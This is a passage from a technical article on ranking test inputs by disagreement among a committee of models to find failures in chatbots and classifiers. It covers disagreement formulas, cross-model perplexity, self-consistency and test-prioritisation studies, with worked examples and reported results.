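These figures are counts of disagreements, which Pei and colleagues treated as errors without having a person judge each one. That is fairly safe if the networks classified the seed correctly and only the lighting changed. But nobody had checked the seeds, so in some cases all three networks may have misclassified the seed in the same way, and the one that changed its answer may have corrected the mistake.

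In three runs on handwritten digits, switching on the neuron term cut the number of differences by 10 to 14% and raised the average distance between the altered images and their seeds by 7 to 30%. This distance measures how much the search changed each image. Pei and colleagues present it as a measure of diversity, but two images can both be far from their seeds and still expose the same fault.

For chatbots, a tester can have another model write variations of a prompt and keep those on which the committee's answers differ. The same search can't be used directly because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixel brightness can, and because it needs the models' weights, which many developers keep private.

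### Running the committee and scoring

Every model should get the same prompt under the same settings, so that differences in the answers come from the models. Even then, a chatbot whose answers vary between runs will sometimes give conflicting answers to the same prompt. If the target does this on 8% of prompts when the tester runs each one twice, a 10% rate of disagreement with another model is weak evidence that the two models differ.

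She also has to decide what counts as a difference. "1847" and "It opened in 1847" are the same answer, so her rule has to recognise equivalent wordings. Two steering angles will almost never match exactly, so she needs to set a tolerance for them. If her rule is too strict, the disagreement region will include many harmless variations, and if it is too loose, the region will leave out real errors. The next section covers the formulas that turn outputs into scores.

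### Selecting a batch

A batch chosen purely by score may be full of near-duplicates, such as 200 prompts that all ask for the number of days between two dates.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when choosing images to label for training. In one comparison, they favoured the images with the largest true classifier error, which they knew only because they already had the labels. Random selection still produced a more accurate classifier. A plot showed that the error-based selection left a large part of the dataset uncovered. Because they were choosing images for training, their result matters to a tester mainly if she wants to find different kinds of failure.

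Their remedy relies on an embedding, which represents each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together. The aim is to choose k inputs, called centers, so that no input in the pool is far from its nearest center. Finding the best possible set takes too long for large pools, but greedy k-center selection comes close. It repeatedly adds the input i with the largest value of

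minⱼ d(i, j),

where d is distance and j runs over the inputs already chosen. In other words, it adds the input that is farthest from its nearest center. The largest remaining gap is guaranteed to be at most twice the smallest one possible.

Repeatedly adding the input farthest from those already selected is a form of even coverage, much like the spacing in adaptive random testing. Multiplying that distance by the input's disagreement score wᵢ gives a compromise between even coverage and targeting disagreement. The rule then adds the input with the largest wᵢ × minⱼ d(i, j), where minⱼ d(i, j) is the distance from input i to the nearest selected input.

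For example, a tester with a budget of three tests might choose from five prompts whose embeddings lie on a line. The tester starts with prompt A, which has the highest score.

| Prompt | Position | Score | Second pick: score × distance to A | Third pick: score × distance to nearer of A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dates) | 0 | 0.9 | chosen | chosen |
| B (dates) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C (unit conversion) | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
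| D (unit conversion) | 6 | 0.7 | **4.2** | chosen |
| E (chess) | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | **1.2** |

The weighted rule picks A, D and E. Going by score alone, she would have tested A, B and D, two of which are about dates and none about chess. Unweighted k-center selection starting from A would have picked E and then C. With the weights, D replaces its neighbour C because the committee disagrees more on D.

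Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version to remove near-duplicates from their generated prompts. They stopped once the remaining candidates fell below a set threshold, rather than fixing the number of prompts in advance.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle. When Sener and Savarese selected 5,000 images, calculating the distances took 104 seconds and the greedy selection took 2 seconds. A more serious weakness is that k-center selection favors isolated inputs. Zhang and colleagues wanted such inputs because an unusual prompt may reveal an unusual failure, but in a pool of raw user prompts, many isolated prompts will be garbled text. Sener and Savarese used a more elaborate version of the method that could leave one input in 10,000 uncovered.

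### Verdicts, updates and stopping

The oracle should judge each answer without knowing its disagreement score, because a judge who expects a failure may be more inclined to see one. If the oracle is a model, it should not belong to the committee, because it would then be judging answers that it may have helped to flag.

Smaller batches let the tester use early verdicts to choose later inputs. If nine of the first ten date questions fail, she should raise the scores of the remaining date questions if she wants as many failures as possible, or lower them if she wants different kinds of failure. K-center selection has an effect similar to lowering the scores if she counts every tested input as a center, because it then automatically picks later batches far from earlier ones. Singha and colleagues label each discrepancy with the rule it tests and the side of the limit it falls on, so that people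 can review related cases together.

She can also use the verdicts to evaluate the committee. If the target was right in 45 of 50 disagreements with one companion, that companion is probably too weak to be useful, and she can replace it.

Most testers will stop when the budget runs out. A tester with money left could stop targeting high-disagreement inputs once a batch's failure rate falls to that of the rest of the pool, but she knows that rate only if she has reserved some tests for inputs with low disagreement scores. DeepXplore stops when it reaches a chosen level of neuron coverage, which doesn't directly measure how many failures remain.

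### Confirming what the test suggests

A disagreement is only a possible failure. Singha and colleagues ran their tests on 38 implementations of five network protocols and found hundreds of discrepancies per protocol. Some came from misconfigured software, and in others the specification arguably allowed more than one behaviour. They reported 42 anomalies to developers, who have so far acknowledged 26 as bugs and fixed 18. Tests could be generated so quickly that interpreting the discrepancies became the bottleneck.

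Chatbots can also disagree without any of them being wrong. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Their disagreement score was high because some suggested safer ways to protect oneself while others only refused. Yet the judges found every answer complied with OpenAI's published rules.

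The oracle's verdict is enough to establish whether a single input causes a failure, but a pattern of failures needs more evidence, because a tester who looks through enough results will find patterns that are due to chance. Suppose she tests ten prompts on each of 20 topics, and the chatbot's true failure rate is 20% on every topic. There is a 49% chance that at least one topic will show five or more failures. If she concludes from those ten prompts alone that the chatbot fails half the time on that topic, she will be wrong.

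The solution is to look for patterns in one part of the data and test them on another. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to compare a model with an altered version of itself. They group prompts by topic and divide each group in two. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first half and proposes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ.

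A second language model then gets the hypothesis and a single prompt and answer from the other half, without being told which version wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version or the other. If the hypothesis is sound, the two versions' answers should get different ratings. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares how two sets of numbers rank against each other, checks whether they do.

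When many hypotheses are tested, some false ones can pass by chance. If 135 hypotheses were all false and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold for passing stricter so that, on average, no more than 5% of the hypotheses that pass should be false. Proposing and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents.

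They first tried the procedure on differences they had created by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one unrelated topic produced a hypothesis that correctly described the persona, and on average 65% of these topics did. But an average of 34.6 out of 35 topics produced a hypothesis that passed the test. So about a third of the topics produced a hypothesis that distinguished the two versions but did not correctly describe what had changed. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that two models differ, but weaker evidence that the hypothesis describes the difference correctly.

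Pope and colleagues then examined three real alterations to models. In reasoning distillation, a developer had trained a small model on a larger model's worked-out reasoning. For knowledge editing, Pope and colleagues changed ten facts directly in a model's weights. In unlearning, researchers had tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements about 135 behavioural traits, BOLD contains text openings that may draw out stereotypes, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

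| Alteration | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model brought up politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even in profiles of entertainers. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the Albanian capital, so the edits had probably affected other topics. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that checks only whether a model would answer "yes" or "no" had found almost no change.

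These hypotheses describe differences, and someone still has to decide which differences are failures. Most people would count the Albanian digressions as failures, but the distilled model's greater willingness to accept human supervision looks like an improvement.

A tester with 10,000 prompts could use the same split by setting aside 3,000 before she looks at any results. If the chatbot seems to misread dates in the other 7,000, she can draw 50 date questions at random from the reserve and have the oracle judge the chatbot's answers. She should keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split so that she doesn't test her hypothesis on near copies of the prompts that suggested it.

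A negative result holds only for the prompts tested. None of the 135 hypotheses about the unlearned model passed on Persona, but on BOLD the same model often left answers blank or got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and warn that their procedure may miss rare failures. They suggest that future versions search for prompts on which the models differ more.

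## How is disagreement measured, and how much does the choice matter?

The tester with 10,000 prompts now has the committee's outputs and needs a score for each prompt. The score determines which prompts go to the oracle, and some common formulas rank the same prompts very differently. The formulas are easiest to compare on questions with a fixed set of answers, where each model gives a probability for every answer.

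### Formulas for a fixed set of answers

Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that give different answers. With K models there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If two of five models answer A and three answer B, 6 of the 10 pairs differ, so the score is 0.6.

Vote entropy treats the answers as votes. The entropy of a set of shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. It is zero when one answer has every vote and highest when the votes are evenly spread. A split of two to three gives −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.97 bits. Five models that give five different answers reach 2.32 bits, so questions with many possible answers would tend to crowd out the yes/no questions in a mixed pool. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid this by dividing vote entropy by its largest possible value, the logarithm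 of the number of models or the number of answers, whichever is smaller. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Both scores ignore confidence, because a model that is 51% sure casts the same vote as one that is 99% sure. The other formulas use the probabilities themselves. Write pᵢ for the prediction of model i and p̄ for the average of all K predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction is H(p̄). Mutual information subtracts the models' own entropies from it:

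mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σᵢ H(pᵢ).

The name "mutual information" comes from a Bayesian interpretation that treats the committee as a sample of the models consistent with the training data. Mutual information is then how much learning the true answer should tell us, on average, about which of those models is right. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used it to choose training examples in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, calling the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

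The same quantity has another name, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and another formula:

(1/K) Σᵢ Σ꜀ pᵢ(c) log₂ (pᵢ(c) / p̄(c)),

where c runs over the possible answers. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far model i's prediction lies from the average. The two formulas agree because the logarithm splits into two parts. The part with pᵢ(c) gives minus the average of the models' own entropies, and the part with p̄(c) gives the entropy of the average. McCallum and Nigam proposed adding up these divergences as a measure of committee disagreement in 1998, as *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (2014) recounts, and *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that theirs is the same term as BALD's.

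The standard deviation can measure disagreement for any numeric output, such as a probability or a grade. For K models, where model i outputs xᵢ and the average is m, the standard deviation is the square root of (1/K) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)².

Four inputs show how much the formulas can differ. For each input, five models give their probabilities that the answer is A rather than B.

| Input | Probability of A | Pairwise disagreement | Vote entropy | Entropy of average | Mutual information | Standard deviation |
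|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | two at 0.99, three at 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 3 | two at 0.55, three at 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 4 | all 0.01, but A is correct | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

For input 2, the average probability is 0.402, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the difference is 0.89 bits. For input 3, the average probability is 0.49, which has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, but each model alone has an entropy of 0.99 bits.

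The entropy of the average prediction ranks inputs 1 and 3 joint first, ahead of input 2, even though the models agree on input 1. Each of the two voting scores gives inputs 2 and 3 the same value. Mutual information and the standard deviation rank input 2 far above input 3, on which a small change in any model could flip that model's vote.

Input 4 ranks last, or ties for last, on every measure. All five models confidently make the same mistake, and no formula applied to these outputs can reveal it.

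All five scores describe the committee as a whole, regardless of which member is the target. On input 2, three of the other four models contradict a target that answered A, but only two contradict a target that answered B. A tester who cares about one target can use the share of other models that contradict it, which is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

### Ambiguous inputs and conflicting models

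Inputs 1 and 2 are uncertain for different reasons. Input 1 might be a blurred photograph that could show a wolf or a husky, so even a model with unlimited training data would give each about even odds. On input 2, the models have learned different things from their training and at least two of them are badly wrong, but more training could settle the answer. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses mutual information to choose galaxies for labelling, describes this second case as confident disagreement.

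Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate the difference between uncertainty and disagreement with coloured coins whose odds a learner has to estimate. Four models put the chance of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 for a red coin, and at 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for a blue one. Each model is about equally unsure of the next toss for either coin, with an average entropy of 0.98 bits for red and 0.99 for blue. But all four predict heads for the red coin, while they split evenly on the blue coin, giving it the highest possible vote entropy. If the red coin lands heads 55% of the time, predicting heads will be wrong 45% of the time, and further training cannot reduce that error.

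A learner that picks examples by plain entropy can waste its labels on noise. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, and both plain entropy and vote counting did poorly. On many real datasets, plain entropy did as well as mutual information, which they took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan got excellent results in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on with a committee of only two models, selecting the examples that the two labelled differently. They doubted that the KL measure had any advantage over vote entropy. For choosing training examples, the formula seems to matter mainly when the data are noisy.

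Input 1 is more attractive to a tester, whose aim is to find failures. If the 51% is accurate, the target is wrong on 49% of such inputs. On input 2, a model picked at random from the five has a 40% or 60% chance of being wrong, depending on which answer is correct. Input 1 is therefore about as likely to reveal a failure as input 2, but mutual information ranks it last.

How useful those failures are to the developer depends on why the target is unsure. If the photograph is ambiguous, the verdict is close to a coin toss and the developer has nothing to fix. But a model may also give 51% because it does not know the answer to a clear question, and that failure is worth finding. The probabilities look the same in both cases. Because a target's uncertainty points to many of its failures, its own entropy, which can be measured without a committee of models, is a serious alternative to disagreement,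 particularly for classifiers.

### Pass rates and grades

Suppose a tester has results from five models on every problem in a benchmark and wants to pick problems for a sixth. Choosing the problems on which results vary most across the five models has a built-in bias.

Let xᵢ be the share of attempts at a problem that model i fails, and let m be the average over the models. Because xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than xᵢ itself, so the average of the squares is at most m. The variance is the average of the squares minus m², which means that

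variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

The limit is highest, at 0.25, when m is one half, and it falls to zero when every model fails or every model succeeds. If each model makes only one attempt, xᵢ is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square and the variance is exactly m(1 − m). With five models, the variance is 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 or 0 as the number of models that fail goes from zero to five. Sorting by variance then simply puts problems of medium difficulty first. Problems that all five models solved come last, together with problems that all five failed, although the sixth model is probably most likely to fail the problems that the other five failed.

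Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) ran into this limit in *Too long; didn't solve*, which used 607 mathematics problems that experts wrote to make leading models fail. Each answer is a single whole number, so scoring was simple. Five models made five attempts at each problem, and their average failure rates ranged from 42% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-4.1.

When models attempt each problem several times, the variance in their failure rates can fall below its maximum of m(1 − m), where m is the average failure rate, so Cabrera and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum. For example, five models could have an average failure rate of 20% on each of three problems. If one model always fails the first problem and the others always solve it, the variance is 0.16 and the ratio is 1. If every model fails one attempt in five on the second, both are 0. If two models fail 60% and 40% of their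 attempts at the third and the others always solve it, the variance is 0.064 and the ratio is 0.4. A high ratio therefore means that the models differ consistently. With only one attempt per model, the ratio would always be 1 and so couldn't be used to rank problems.

The ratio is also undefined when m is 0 or 1, because it would require dividing by zero. Excluding those problems reduced the set from 607 to 517. Because the problems were so hard, most of the 90 excluded were probably ones that every model failed on every attempt. A tester who filtered a benchmark this way would throw out its hardest problems.

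The limit can also distort conclusions about what causes disagreement. Longer problems had somewhat higher failure rates, with a rank correlation of 0.28. When most attempts at most problems already fail, anything that makes a problem harder lowers the limit on its variance, so the models will appear to agree more on long problems even if length affects disagreement in no other way. After dividing the variance by this limit, Cabrera and colleagues still found a weak negative correlation of −0.21 between length and disagreement. They treat it as exploratory because five models with five attempts each can produce only a limited set of values.

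When models are graded on a scale from a to b, the variance of their grades cannot exceed (b − m)(m − a), where m is the mean grade, so an input that all models do badly on leaves little room for disagreement. Unlike vote entropy, the standard deviation reflects how far apart the grades are. On a scale from 1 to 5, the grades 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 have a standard deviation of 1.96 and the grades 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 have one of 0.49, but their vote entropy is the same because both split two to three.

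### Scoring free text

A chatbot writes sentences, so the tester has to turn them into something that a formula can compare.

If each answer is a letter, a number or a name, a tester can extract it, check whether the models' answers match exactly, and use the results to calculate pairwise disagreement or vote entropy. For short factual answers in varying words, she can have a language model group the ones that mean the same and count each group as one answer. Ten answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 1.16 bits. When all ten come from repeated runs of a single model, this score is called semantic entropy and measures how consistent that model is. If the answers come from different models, the score also measures disagreement between them.

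Longer answers rarely match exactly, and the tester may care about only one aspect of them. She can have a judge grade that aspect on a rubric and measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the grades. Zhang and colleagues did this with a 0-to-6 rubric for how strongly an answer favours a given value. Two answers that differ only in ways the rubric leaves out will count as the same.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) proposes two scores that need only one written answer, the target's. The companion reads the question and that answer, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities show how well the companion could have predicted the target's answer.

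Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures the companion's surprise at the tokens the target wrote. If the answer has T tokens and the companion gives the t-th one probability qₜ, then

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln qₜ).

CMP is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a CMP of about 1.1. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, the CMP is about 5.

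Cross-model entropy (CME) is the average entropy of the companion's predictions at the same positions. It measures how unsure the companion was about what would come next, regardless of what the target wrote. Suppose the target says that a bridge opened in 1874, and treat the year as a single token. If the companion is 98% sure of 1847, it gives 1874 a probability of at most 2%, so CMP is at least 50 while CME is low. If the companion considers 20 years equally likely, including 1874, CMP is only 20 but CME is high.

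When an answer is a single token, CME measures the companion's uncertainty about the question, not its disagreement with the target. The companion has only the question as input before the first token of an answer, so on a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, CME is the same whichever letter the target chose.

### How well the text scores rank errors

Two studies from 2026 compare how well scores of this kind detect errors. The researchers had a verdict on every answer and calculated each score's AUROC, which is 0.5 for an uninformative score. The results are evidence about how to order tests, but neither study applied a limited testing budget to the top-ranked tests or counted distinct faults.

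The difference matters because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while a tester runs only the top-ranked inputs. Suppose two scores each rank ten inputs, two of which are failures. The first score ranks the failures 1st and 6th, and the second ranks them 3rd and 4th. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Testing the top two inputs finds one failure with the first score and none with the second. Testing the top four finds one with the first and both with the second.

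Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, from five families: two from Qwen2.5, two from Llama 3, and one each from Gemma 3, Mistral and OLMo 3. They paired each target model with a companion at least as accurate, and used up to 2,000 questions from each benchmark. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions, answered once with a background passage and once without) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems, solved step by step).

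The table gives the mean AUROC over the pairs in which the companion was more than five percentage points more accurate. It also gives the companion's extra computation per answer, where 1 means reading the answer once and T is the answer's length in tokens.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | no companion |
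| Asking the companion "Is this correct?" | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | about 1 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Exact mismatch with the companion's answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1 to T |
| Semantic entropy of 10 target answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 10 to 10T, plus grouping |

The simplest comparison did best on three of the four tasks and came within 0.02 of the best on the fourth. It takes more compute than CMP because the companion has to generate its own answer, one token at a time. The difference is large on GSM8K, where answers ran to 256 tokens, but small on MMLU, where they had at most 5. A tester who has run the whole committee already has those answers.

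Exact mismatch between two models has only two values, so the tester can calculate its AUROC by hand as the average of the recall and the share of successes on which the models agree. In the earlier example, where the target failed on 400 of 10,000 prompts, the disagreements contained 60% of the failures, and the models agreed on 92% of the successes. This gives an AUROC of 0.76, the same as on MMLU, and a lift of 6. But the targets in this study got between 16% and 95% of the questions wrong, and a lift of 6 is impossible at all but the lowest of these rates. The rarer failures of a reliable model also may not be as easy to rank.

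A score with two values also gives every disagreement the same score. If the models disagree on 1,000 prompts and the budget covers 500, the tester still has to choose among them, and she could use CMP to rank them.

CMP's advantage over the target's own entropy is largest when the target is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana sorted the MMLU answers of the target, OLMo 7B, by whether it and its companion, Llama 8B, were right. When only the target was wrong, its average CMP was nine times the average of the other three cases, while its own entropy was about the same in all four. The other three cases include questions that both models got wrong, so CMP doesn't detect shared failures either.

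On GSM8K, CMP is much weaker, and averaging over a long answer may be part of the reason. If the companion assigns 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 each and one wrong number a probability of 0.01, CMP is 1.21, hardly above the 1.11 for an answer without the mistake. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because scoring only the final number gave a mean AUROC of 0.62 over eight pairs, against 0.66 for the full solution. Perhaps the companion assigns the wrong final number a high probability because the preceding reasoning leads to it.

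Asking the companion directly whether the answer was correct scored near chance on three of the tasks. On GSM8K it scored 0.60 in the table but 0.46 in a separate run on eight of the pairs, so this method seems sensitive to details such as the prompt. All the companions were small models, and much stronger judges may do better.

### Choosing the companion

On MMLU, the size of the companion's accuracy lead over the target made little difference. The highest AUROC for CMP, 0.90, came from two models of similar size, OLMo 7B as the target and Qwen 7B as the companion. On TriviaQA with the passage, companions with a larger lead did better, with a correlation of 0.63 between the accuracy gap and AUROC. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident errors on multiple-choice questions, while on open questions a companion of similar ability may have the same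 gaps in knowledge as the target.

The worst result came from one of the pairs closest in accuracy. With Mistral 7B as the target and Qwen 7B as the companion, accuracies on TriviaQA with the passage were 64% and 65%, and the AUROC of CMP fell to 0.42. A tester who followed CMP's ranking would probably have done worse than with a random order. On the same pair, CME reached 0.77 and the target's own entropy reached 0.85.

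Gorbett and Jana say that cross-model disagreement loses its signal when the companion shares the target's gaps in knowledge or has nearly the same accuracy. But shared gaps alone should only lower the AUROC to about 0.5. For it to fall further, the companion's perplexity must have tended to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Two other results suggest that wording played a part. Ranking Mistral's answers by its own perplexity, without a companion, gave an even lower AUROC of 0.30. When OLMo 7B was the target, the same companion was 13 points more accurate than OLMo, but CMP still reached only 0.47, while CME reached 0.84. CMP penalises correct answers in unexpected words, which Gorbett and Jana list as a separate limitation, and CME is less sensitive to phrasing.

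They did not test companions weaker than the target. A developer with a leading model will usually be in exactly that position.

### Disagreement and self-consistency

Measuring disagreement between models requires running other models, and the tester could use those extra runs on the target instead. Asking the target the same question ten times shows how consistent its answers are, a measure called self-consistency. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures using an equal number of answers.

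The scores use a measure of text similarity that has a maximum of 1, for identical meaning. The target's inconsistency is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. The total score is 1 minus the average similarity between the target's answers and the committee's. Disagreement is the total minus the inconsistency, so it counts only the differences between models that go beyond the target's own variation.

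Suppose the target's answers to a question have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.60 to the other models' answers. Its inconsistency is 0.05, its disagreement is 0.35 and its total is 0.40. If both similarities are 0.60 on another question, the inconsistency is 0.40, the disagreement is 0 and the total is again 0.40. The total is the sum of inconsistency and disagreement, just as the entropy of the average in the formulas for fixed answers is the sum of the models' own average entropy and the mutual information.

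Hamidieh and colleagues used a committee of five models, each from a different developer and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model took a turn as the target. The prompts came from ten tasks, with 100 from each. Self-consistency was computed from ten answers by the target, and the other two scores from two answers by each of the five models. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged the answers against reference answers. The table gives the AUROC on six of the tasks, averaged over the five targets.

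| Task | Self-consistency | Disagreement alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (some questions have several readings) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

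Disagreement alone beat self-consistency on only three of the ten tasks, and on TruthfulQA the difference was negligible. The total averaged higher than self-consistency on all ten. When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all models and tasks, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.707 and the total had 0.746.

This supports the earlier suspicion about mutual information. Subtracting the target's own uncertainty gives a purer measure of disagreement, but that uncertainty is also a sign of failure. A tester looking for failures does better to compare the target's answers directly with the other models' answers, without the subtraction.

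The averages over tasks and models are more reliable than the individual figures. Several target models answered about 97% of the 100 CoQA prompts correctly, so each one's AUROC is based on only about three wrong answers.

Disagreement contributed most where the target kept giving the same answer. Even in the 5% of cases where the target's answers were least inconsistent, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement scores than right ones. Where the target's answers varied a lot, disagreement separated right from wrong less well. Running the target more times did not make up for leaving out the companion models. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from the target gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93.

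The kind of task also matters. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much the sets of questions that the models got right overlapped on each task. Disagreement was a better guide to errors on tasks with more overlap (a correlation of 0.72). When there is little overlap, the models have different strengths, so the target may be right where the others are wrong and get a high disagreement score for a correct answer. This can also happen on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising an article.

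Strong targets are especially prone to this. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, at 69%, and disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.35 for it, because the other models contradicted it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Its total score reached 0.63, below the 0.73 of self-consistency. But on TriviaQA, the total score beat self-consistency even for a 32-billion-parameter target several times the size of its companions. It also did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for two commercial models, GPT-4o (0.70 against 0.59) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.58 against 0.53). Both models are well behind today's leading systems.

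Most of the benefit came from small committees. A single companion beat self-consistency for Mistral 7B, and adding a second usually brought the largest improvement. Copies of the target with random noise added to their weights helped less than models from other developers.

The method of comparing texts mattered as much as the choice between scores. Hamidieh and colleagues normally used embeddings, but on TriviaQA they also tried a model that estimates whether one answer logically implies another. This raised the AUROC of the total from 0.82 to 0.89 for Mistral 7B, and by 0.005 to 0.05 for the other four targets. The AUROC of self-consistency hardly changed. Embeddings may place "It opened in 1847" and "It opened in 1874" close together because the wording is so similar, which makes a real conflict look like agreement. Before scoring the whole pool, a tester can read a few dozen pairs of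 answers to check that the comparison separates conflicting answers from those that differ only in wording.

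## Does it find more failures in image and text classifiers?

This is easiest to check on classifiers, which sort images or texts into fixed classes, because labelled test sets are available for them. On ordinary test data, choosing inputs with the best committees of model variants finds failures much sooner than testing in random order, but choosing them by the target model's own uncertainty works nearly as well. The committees' advantage is clearer on some sets of images that an attacker has altered.

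The studies compare three kinds of score:

- **Structural coverage** records which of the target's neurons an input activates.
- **Single-model uncertainty** uses only the probabilities that the target assigns to the possible classes.
- **Variant disagreement** compares the outputs of several versions of the target, such as copies with some neurons switched off or copies saved during training. This is the only one of the three that uses a committee.

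Results from single-model uncertainty are some evidence about committees, because both methods select many of the same inputs. A classifier is unsure about inputs near the boundary between two classes. A small change to its weights moves that boundary, so its variants tend to disagree there too. If uncertainty finds many failures in a pool, a committee of variants will probably find many of them as well. But success with uncertainty isn't evidence about errors that the target makes confidently, and testers need a second model most for those errors.

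### Early results against neuron coverage

*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of ranking inputs. The first was the entropy of the target's probabilities. The second used dropout, running the network 10 or 100 times with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, so that each run used a slightly different variant of the network. The third was surprise, which measures how far an input's activations are from those for the training data.

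They tested these scores on classifiers of handwritten digits and on TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its angle to that line from runway images. TaxiNet outputs numbers rather than class probabilities, so the variance between dropout runs can be calculated for it but entropy cannot. APFD, which is about 50 for a random order, ranged from 88 to 94.8 on the digits, so the lowest APFD in the study, 74.9, came from TaxiNet.

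Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score that has since become a standard baseline. If the target gives class i a probability of pᵢ, then

DeepGini = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

This is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the target's probabilities will differ. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The score is therefore the expected disagreement between two members of an imaginary committee that draw their labels from those probabilities. If the target is confidently wrong, the members almost always agree and the score is low.

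Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini's ordering of test inputs with orderings by seven coverage criteria on eight image classifiers. They rescaled APFD so that the best possible order scores 1, which makes the rescaled score equal to AUROC. On a small digit classifier, DeepGini scored 0.984, neuron coverage scored between 0.38 and 0.64 depending on the threshold, and surprise-based coverage scored 0.66. DeepGini ranked the 10,000 images in under half a second, while one of the coverage criteria took more than nine hours and scored 0.60.

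Coverage did badly partly because it reaches its maximum after so few images. With one threshold, 22 images activated every neuron that the whole set of 10,000 could activate. None of the other 9,978 could add coverage, so the method had no basis for choosing among them.

Some of the coverage scores are hard to believe, however. One criterion counts only the few most active neurons in each layer, so every image has the same coverage. Once 86 images had reached the maximum, the method should have ordered the rest at random and scored about 0.5. Instead it scored 0.023, which means nearly all the errors came at the very end, so something other than coverage must have determined the order. But the replication study *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* supports the general conclusion about coverage.

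### A comparison with 23 other methods

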